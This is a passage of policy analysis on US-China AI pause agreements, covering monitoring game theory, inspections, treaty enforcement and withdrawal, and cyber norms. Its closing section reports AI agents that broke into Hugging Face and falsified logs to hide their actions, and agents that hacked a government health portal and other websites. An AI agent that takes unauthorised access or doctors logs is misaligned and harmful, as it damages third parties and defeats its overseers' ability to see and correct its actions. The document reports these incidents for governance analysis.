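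Monitoring can change this by making it risky to cheat. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret advance, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheat that succeeds gets T. If inspectors find the advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

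C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

The number ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. If the window halves, inspectors have to find secret advances twice as often to deter cheating at the same ξ.

Each country also has to be willing to pay for the monitoring. If a unit of monitoring costs each country η, a country that joins gets C − ηm, and one that refuses ends up in a race and gets R. It will therefore join only if

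m ≤ (C − R)/η.

A pause is possible only when some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions for both countries. The response window must therefore be at least ηξ/(C − R), which Gan calls the critical window.

With the baseline payoffs, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27 = 0.056 discoveries a month, and the critical window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded values. At the start of the pause the follower's window is 12 months, so deterring cheating takes only 0.032 discoveries a month, or about one every 31 months. This lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 from racing.

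One discovery every 31 months is very little monitoring. At that rate, inspectors would catch only 32% of secret advances in time, and the other 68% would succeed. The monitoring still deters cheating, because a secret advance is worth 3.2 to the rival if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught, which averages 2.5, the same as complying. But this only works if the rival calculates as the model assumes. If its leaders value control more than expected, or like to gamble, they may cheat anyway and will probably get away with it.

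Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, a cheat would have a 51% chance of success at the start of the pause. A defence ministry would surely want better odds. Holding that chance to 10% would require inspectors to make about 0.19 discoveries a month, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop capability research but continue to build data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows more slowly, doubling every year. If the follower cheats in month 24, its capability and the visible gap are the same as when the pause began, but it has four times the research capacity, so it catches up much sooner than if it had cheated at the start.

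| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept the burden of inspections. A fixed detection standard would also become outdated. A promise to detect any secret advance within a year might be adequate on the first day, but a follower that cheated in month 12 would overtake the leader in 8.6 months.

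Gan recalculates the date under different assumptions:

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both carry out the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's example, when both states pause, the research reduces the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the window still shrinks as long as this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

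If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is only 3.45 months. The agreement does not actually collapse at month 31.8, because by then a 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.79 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day.

The five-year pause in Plan A would run past all of these dates. But Forethought infers from the plan that compute would double only about every 13 months. At that rate, the window would shrink more slowly than in Gan's baseline. If states froze the number of chips as well as capability research, compute would no longer shorten the window. This is a strong argument for including chip production in any long pause.

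### Close rivals and unequal stakes

An agreement is harder to sustain when the follower has nearly as much compute as the leader. Gan finds that a follower with equal compute but a six-month lag in capability could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. As a result, the two countries could not start an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring, though they could at half that cost.

Two equally capable countries have a different problem, because any secret advance immediately puts one of them ahead. Whether they can cooperate, and for how long, depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

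LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, argues that if the United States and China are about equal, each has to take the possibility of losing seriously, which makes calling off the race together more attractive than racing. This is compatible with Gan's result, since parity could make both governments want an agreement more but also make it harder to keep.

American policy advice mostly favours a wider lead. A report from IFP, a think tank, recommends preparing verification measures with China. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of that report, also favours extending the American lead to gain leverage and time to manage risks. A longer lead lengthens the response window, but if it also means that the leader would win more control in an open race, the follower has less to gain from cooperating. If the leader expected 55% of the control instead of half, Gan's date would fall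 from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% to month 2.9. Gan does not model both effects together, so it is unclear whether a wider lead would help overall.

### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 is an illustrative result, not a forecast. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. Gan also holds the leader's window, the time the follower would have to respond if the leader cheated, at a constant 12 months. If that window also shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

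The baseline also assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, whereas the risk in Gan's own simulation is 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the leader to threaten one credibly, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. Gan also tries a 28% risk. The threat is then credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1. Governments therefore have to fear a race enough to accept the pause, but not so much that they would never resume racing.

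Whether the follower's cheating matters depends on what counts as winning. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic loss. But in the simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to reach AI that beats top human scientists in every field. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, but the shrinking window is a real danger if a lead of a few months is enough to do serious damage, for instance through cyberattacks.

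The model also makes inspections look more reliable than they would be. Gan assumes that every discovery is true and public, whereas real monitors raise false alarms and governments argue about evidence. But the model covers one round of decisions at a time, and two countries that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly might cooperate more easily.

Even if both conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will race even though they have paid for inspectors. The right amount of monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government must also expect the other to comply.

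### When inspections threaten security

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the harm from the secrets it exposes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats the money spent on inspectors as negligible and argues that the main obstacle is what inspectors learn. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would be tempted to exploit the information. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states can't make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

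Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself more than any weapons. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the two countries went to war in 2003.

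Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so ordinary spying was enough to check compliance. To check land and air forces, inspectors would have had to visit factories and depots. Britain resisted such inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise of help against Germany.

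The 1987 missile treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes find inspections that rival states will accept. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept them either. Negotiators later settled for narrower access and a sensor that kept the design of permitted missiles secret.

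A frontier data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but like an interwar aircraft factory, it can switch from civilian to military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. Inspectors checking for forbidden training might also learn about military projects and security flaws.

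Coe and Vaynman are probably right that, for AI, money is a smaller problem than exposed secrets. An inspectorate that cost several billion dollars a year would be cheap compared with the industry it inspected. It therefore makes sense to include the damage from exposed secrets in Gan's monitoring cost. If that damage raised the baseline cost by about three quarters, the two countries could not reach an agreement even on the first day. Leaks could also shorten the response window directly, because a follower that learned the leader's methods from inspections would catch up faster.

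Coe and Vaynman suggest several ways to ease the trade-off. A trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, if both sides believed the inspector was impartial and free of spies. Better sensors could let states check more from outside. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements with each other more easily, but this does little to help the United States and China. Instruments that confirm compliance without exposing code would help most, since they would reduce both the temptation to cheat and the fear of inspection.

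### Treaties that enforce themselves

Nobody can force two great powers to keep a treaty, so the treaty has to give them reasons to comply. The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem mainly in environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties could achieve little when many countries shared a resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, explains that a self-enforcing treaty has to ensure that no country gains by staying out or cheating. The other parties also have to want to carry out the punishment instead of forgiving the cheat and starting again.

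Suppose that a country loses 4 each time it cooperates in a round, while every country, including itself, gains 3. If two countries cooperate, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. If one cheats, it then has to make amends by cooperating alone for a round. The other country gets 3 in that round, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving the cheat immediately, so it prefers to carry out the punishment.

With five countries, the four punishers would also get 3 each, but they would get 15 − 4 = 11 each if they let everyone go back to cooperating. They would therefore rather forgive, and a country thinking of cheating knows this. Even three countries are too many with these numbers, because each punisher would get 3 instead of 5. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation if they care enough about the future, but large groups can do so only when the total gains are small.

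Real treaties give some support to the idea that cooperation is easier to sustain among a few countries. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific fur seal treaty, which had just four parties, as a success. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but Barrett argues that industrial countries stood to gain so much from banning the harmful chemicals that each would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted. AI looks less favourable, because a country that stopped development alone would have reason to fear the others. This favours starting with the United States and China, though Barrett assumes identical countries that can see each other's actions, and neither assumption holds for these two.

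Barrett's test also exposes a weakness in the threat that sustains Gan's pause. If inspectors catch a country cheating, both countries go back to racing and get 1.0 each. Since they would get 2.5 each by agreeing to pause again, they would have a strong reason to renegotiate, and a government that expected a quick return to the pause would be less deterred from cheating. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that a country that has started to advance cannot stop.

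Barrett's alternative is a strategy called Getting Even, in which the cheat must cooperate for as many rounds as it cheated while the others defect. In an AI agreement, the wronged country might advance as far as the cheat did, and then both would pause again. This would be a more believable punishment than an endless race and would restore the balance between them. But every round of cheating and getting even would bring both countries closer to the systems they had agreed not to build.

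## Violations, non-members, revision and withdrawal

Barrett's punishments start once every country can see that another has cheated. A real accusation would more likely start with a satellite image of an odd building or a tip from an engineer, and the accused government would deny it. The parties would then have to assess the accusation and respond before the window for doing so closed.

### From suspicion to response

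An honest government could breach the MIRI agreement by missing a deadline. The agreement gives parties 120 days to move any cluster above 16 H100s into a declared facility, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect that registering the smallest clusters would take until the second year.

A party that suspects another of a violation first notifies it and the executive council. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection. Until the inspectors get in, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the party give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", a term that covers sabotage,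 seizure of chips and military attack.

This might work well enough against a small country, but the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself, and probably a finding against itself too. Any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may take protective actions as a last resort without prior approval, and the council reviews them afterwards. Under this draft, the United States would therefore need China's consent to inspect a suspicious building in Shanghai, but could bomb it without that consent if it had such evidence and no other option.

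The treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a simple majority of its 15-seat council approve an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections harder to block, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

Parties could also rely on the general law of treaties. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state commits a material breach if it violates a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the other may then suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". A secret project to build superintelligence would surely qualify, so one proven breach could free every party to race to build it. A party must normally give three months' notice before suspending,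 except in cases of special urgency.

### The dispute over force

Scher and colleagues put several conditions on protective actions. Unless time is short, a state must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its targets and say what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or pursue regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The draft's notes cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed inspectors.

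Treaties usually leave such threats implicit. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think the agreement depends on deterrence and that clear rules make misuse less likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would attack dangerous rival projects even without a treaty. They could use planted or extorted insiders to tamper with training data, have hackers quietly spoil a training run or, in an extreme case, fire missiles at above-ground data centres, which nobody can currently defend. If so, the clause on force would regulate a danger that already exists. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so those precedents are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre.

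The clause also has a serious legal problem. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers think a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. Scher and colleagues go further and argue that the scale and speed of the threat may justify pre-emptive action. However, a training run is not an armed attack, and the harm might be years away or never come.

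States cannot solve this by signing a treaty, because their obligations under the Charter override any that conflict with them. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states cannot exempt themselves. Most international lawyers count the ban on aggression among these norms. Under Article 44, removing the offending clause would not save the rest of the treaty. If a court found that the clause on force conflicted with the ban, the compute caps would be void too, so negotiators would be wise to leave that clause out.

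Defenders of the clause could reply that parties consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, and that a state's consent can make foreign military action lawful. But a government could withdraw its consent even after an attack had been launched, and a non-party would never have given it. The Security Council could authorize an attack, but the United States and China can each veto one. The council also has no army of its own, and *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that states have never concluded any of the agreements that the Charter envisaged for putting forces at the UN's disposal.

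### States that stay out

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the MIRI agreement, worries that such a state could build superintelligence. It also worries that the state could host laboratories that moved abroad to escape the rules, hire some of the few people who can advance frontier AI, or undercut companies that have to pay for compliance. Even if the state did none of these things, the parties would have to keep watching it.

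The group would offer non-members access to the members' computing clusters for beneficial uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members and would ban imports of their AI services. The research ban would also apply abroad, so a scientist who moved to a non-member to continue banned work would risk arrest. The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for the trade measures because it restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with non-parties, which gave importing countries a reason to join.

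Denying chips to an outsider would take time to work. Its existing chips would gradually wear out, but if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, it could lose two thirds of its chips every year and still train equally capable models. The MIRI group argues that a country with little compute would need many years to make such progress on its own. This is plausible as long as the research ban holds everywhere else.

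The law also limits how hard members can press other states to join. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was procured by an unlawful threat of force. A government that joined because others had threatened to attack its data centres could later argue that it was never bound. That argument would be weaker if members had used sanctions instead.

In late 2026, the countries that control the chip supply chain were organising without China. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for AI) reports that the partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed. Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".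 The United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China therefore already faces the penalty that the MIRI plan would impose on non-members, although the plan needs China as a founding member. Washington could offer to relax those restrictions if China joined, but it would give up part of its lead.

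Scher and colleagues describe a route to the full agreement in six stages, as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

| Stage | What would happen | Closest thing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two leaders jointly renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips. | An unwritten understanding that humans stay involved in military decisions |
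| 2 | Officials get secure lines to each other. Each country confidentially reports its most consequential systems every year and gives notice of large training runs. | A planned line for reporting AI incidents |
| 3 | They negotiate binding limits and test ways to check how chips are used. | Nothing |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect. | Nothing |
| 5 | Countries use the halt to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. | Research, but no halt |
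| 6 | The world builds superintelligence safely. | Nothing |

The first two stages require neither government to give up much, and even these are incomplete. VOA reported in mid-November that the incident line was not yet operating. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. The third stage would be much harder, because each country would have to let the other test inspections on its chips.

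### When to loosen the limits

Under both drafts, officials could raise the compute cap without amending the agreement. In the MIRI version, the technical body could change the cap unless the US-China council vetoed it, while the book's treaty would require a majority of the council. Changes to an agreement's purposes or voting rules would need an amendment. The United States and China could amend the MIRI agreement by themselves, while other parties could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Normally an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. Under the book's treaty, any party, however small, could block an amendment that all the others wanted.

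Neither draft sets a test for when to loosen the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has succeeded for years, there is a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and there is a cautious global AI project and strong controls on misuse, but they leave the details open.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines these relaxation conditions. Finke imagines a training cap signed by China and the NATO countries, with the United States about seven months ahead and no way for the parties to switch off each other's chips. The paper surveys a range of arms control and environmental treaties, and none specifies a result that would end the treaty because it had done its job. Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition, in this order of importance:

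1. **Accuracy:** it should be met only when the risks are really under control, even if companies try to game it or someone wants to keep the limits for other reasons.
2. **Sovereignty:** each state should keep a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
3. **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
4. **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

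Finke scores the candidates as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
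| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties choose a condition later | Not scored | High | Not scored | Medium |

Some of these scores look generous. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a strict requirement of no incidents might never be met. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. Finke acknowledges that a safe record under the cap is little evidence of what would happen without it. If the limits instead lasted until a global project formed with a particular country as a member, that country could keep them in place by refusing to join.

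Progress in preparedness is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to define. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the agreement still substantially reduced the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years. Governments might reject the answer because they cared more about unemployment or were less cautious than the experts. The council could instead set specific technical problems, such as building a useful AI system with mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements, though many developers consider that problem too hard to solve.

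Safety tests are more practical but can make a system look safer than it is. In one case that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When an open challenge let the public try, several people succeeded within five days. A condition based on the first test would have loosened the limits too early.

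Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept these conditions, and if they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 ozone convention and its later protocol, except that the limits would come first and the conditions for lifting them later.

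This sensibly avoids fixing a scientific standard before anyone knows what it should be. But it gives a lot of power to whichever state most wants to resume development. That state could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that a subset of the parties could decide if unanimity seemed unlikely, but this would help only if the subset excluded that state. Companies would also know the end date and could prepare to scale up as soon as it arrived.

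### How a state can leave

*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer) compares negotiating an exit clause to discussing divorce before a wedding. Even so, *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes such clauses as pervasive.

Leaving a treaty is difficult if it has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, Article 56 allows a state to leave without that consent only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give at least 12 months' notice.

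Article 62 lets a state withdraw if circumstances change fundamentally, but only under narrow conditions. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the state's consent, and the change must radically transform its remaining obligations. Finke thinks a party might invoke the article if a non-party gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. But the article also requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and people who design AI agreements have discussed this one for years, so a state that relied on Article 62 would probably fail.

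Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the party judges this for itself, its main obligation under the clause is to give notice and, in some treaties, reasons.

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
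| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody left, but Russia's president admitted a violation |
| Ozone convention (1985) | One year, after the first four years | Nobody left |
| New START (2010) | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
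| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after the first three years | The United States left twice |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text says three.)

North Korea reversed its first withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before the notice period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it blamed American hostility and a resolution by the nuclear inspectorate. Many governments still do not accept that it left lawfully, and the Security Council imposed sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test. Neither the legal dispute nor the sanctions stopped the weapons programme. The biological weapons case is arguably worse, because a state that cheats while staying in a treaty gives no notice.

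Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal from an AI agreement. If a non-party that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre, the parties need to be free of the cap before the non-party can catch up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four, so Finke chooses the shorter time. Four months is longer than the notice required by roughly 28% of the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010).

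The result depends heavily on the cap. Finke assumes a limit near the size of current frontier training runs, which require an enormous building. But 1,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and an outsider could probably install that many in an existing building in much less than four months. By the same reasoning, the notice period would have to be shorter. If the parties could reliably track outsiders' chips, they would have earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period.

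Notice works differently between the parties. If China gave four months' notice on 1 January, the United States could give notice the same day, and both would be free of the agreement on 1 May. China would therefore gain much less by leaving openly than by cheating. A longer notice period would mainly give diplomats more time to persuade China to stay.

Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad, and it could still face protective actions after leaving. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they could readily find in earlier treaties. These terms would deter a casual exit, but a great power that had decided to race for advanced AI would be very unlikely to comply with them.

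One good reason to make leaving easier is that more governments may join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that an exit clause works as insurance. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from an AI agreement, but sees a one-in-five chance that circumstances will change and it will lose 60 instead. If it could never leave, its expected payoff would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so it would stay out. If an easy exit limited the loss to 10, the expected payoff would be 6, and it would join. If a longer notice period raised that loss to 30, the expected payoff would still be 2.

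But if governments expect a rival to leave when the agreement becomes inconvenient, they will keep their own chips and researchers ready for a race, and the agreement will restrain everyone less. Requiring a long notice period is a reasonable compromise for most countries because it keeps the option to withdraw while preventing a sudden departure. It is harder to impose on the United States and China, whose departure would do the most damage and who could refuse to sign unless they can leave easily.

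## Cyber operations and AI incidents that cross borders

Two governments could take years to negotiate compute caps and exit clauses, and in that time an existing model could break into a hospital's computer network in a third country. States therefore need rules about hacking and a quick way to alert each other when something goes wrong. They have negotiated over hacking since 1998 and have agreed on quite a lot, but they have barely started on AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm or gains access it was not given.

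### What states have agreed about hacking

Russia first brought the subject to the UN. For years, most of the work took place in closed groups of 15 to 20 government experts, who issued a report only if they all agreed. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts four such reports between 2010 and 2021. Working groups open to every UN member then took over, and the last one ended in consensus in July 2025.

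Governments now agree that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers, but they don't agree on how. Most cyber operations, such as stealing files or hiding in a network, fall well short of the armed attack that would justify self-defence. The 2025 report left this question for later.

The experts' 2015 report also set out eleven voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. Three of them are restraints: states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Under the other eight, states should:

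- cooperate to make computer systems more secure
- weigh all the evidence after an incident, including how hard it is to name the attacker
- help each other against criminals and terrorists
- respect human rights online
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer requests for help from a country under attack
- keep technology supply chains secure
- report software flaws responsibly

Meyer, a senior adviser to the Swiss group ICT4Peace, thinks states often ignore these norms. Many states have apparently planted malicious software in their rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. The software does no damage while it sits unused, so a government could argue that it has kept to the wording of the norms.

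Since May 2024, states have also had a points-of-contact directory, which lists a diplomat and a technical expert in each participating country whom other states can contact about a cyber incident. It comes with a standard message template, and officials test the contacts periodically. It is probably the most useful result of the talks for AI incidents, because it already exists and is not limited to two countries.

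In 2026 the talks gained a permanent forum, the UN Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed it in resolution 80/16, and its first substantive session took place from 20 to 24 July. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the mechanism will run in five-year cycles, with annual meetings for four years and a review conference in the fifth. Two working groups, one on specific threats and one on helping countries build their defences, were due to meet for the first time on 7 December.

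The Mechanism decides by consensus, which caused trouble immediately. At an organisational meeting in March, Russia disputed how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had won the nomination, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Russia, China, Iran and three other states then insisted that all members approve the people who would run the working groups. López appointed them, and in July the Chinese delegate complained that nobody had ever done so without consensus. The session's automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), also records Kiribati's worry that the groups would spend their first two years on settled questions. Individual states had also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, and they did not have to give a reason.

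The new body can discuss AI, which the previous working group had no mandate to do. López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026) lists AI's effects on cybersecurity among the EU's priorities, alongside ransomware and critical infrastructure.

### A new treaty or the existing law

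Russia wants a binding treaty on state conduct in cyberspace, and in 2023 it submitted an outline with a few allies. It argues that a norm gives weaker countries little protection if a state can ignore it without breaking the law. The EU, the United States and many others reply that the UN Charter is already binding and that states should apply it before writing more rules. They also distrust the Russian outline because it covers "information security", which could include what people say online as well as attacks on computers. China leans towards Russia. According to Digital Watch, it was the only delegation in March to stress that developing the rules further mattered as much as carrying them out.

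The voluntary norms have restrained states poorly, as Russia's argument implies. But a binding ban would also restrain them poorly as long as nobody could prove who had broken it. ICT4Peace more modestly proposes that states regularly review each other's conduct in cyberspace, as they do for human rights at the UN. A government would at least have to explain its conduct in public, though it could still deny everything.

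People sometimes confuse this proposed treaty with the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia also initiated and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. That convention covers crime, not governments' own operations. Parties must outlaw acts such as breaking into computers and help each other collect electronic evidence. About 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China and Russia but not the United States, and it stays open for signature until 31 December 2026. It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN convention on organised crime also needed 40 ratifications and took almost three years from adoption to enter into force, so the cybercrime convention was probably still not close to taking effect in late 2026.

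Even in force, it would do little about AI accidents. Its offences generally cover only intentional acts, so a company might not have committed any of them if an AI agent it was testing broke into a foreign computer without being told to.

### Why limits on cyber weapons are hard to write

Arms control treaties usually count or ban objects. But a cyber weapon is mostly knowledge of a mistake in somebody's software, and defenders need the same knowledge to fix the mistake. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret to use for spying. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017. A month later WannaCry, a self-spreading program that used the same flaw, disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, although nobody seems to have targeted them.

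Inspections would make matters worse. A state can show inspectors a missile and still be able to use it afterwards, but if it showed them a secret software flaw, the other side would fix the flaw and the weapon would be useless. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe therefore has almost no solution for cyber weapons.

Then somebody has to name the attacker, which is difficult because hackers work through computers they have rented or taken over in other countries, and they can plant false clues. In February 2018, malicious software crashed computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Traces in its code pointed to North Korea, but more than two years later, in October 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers. Intelligence agencies sometimes know who was responsible much earlier but keep quiet to protect their sources. International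 law lets a victim take countermeasures only against the state responsible, so a victim that takes them against the wrong country breaks the law itself.

For these reasons, existing agreements mostly limit targets and purposes, not tools. A ban on disabling hospitals can be written in one sentence, and everyone can see when a hospital stops working, even if they can't tell who caused it. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, and they set up a hotline for related cybercrime cases. Chinese thefts seemed to decline for a while, though the decline may have begun before the deal. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

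### When no government ordered the attack

The UN norms were written for deliberate attacks. But an AI agent, which carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can break into a system because that helps it finish its task.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was breached in July 2026. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

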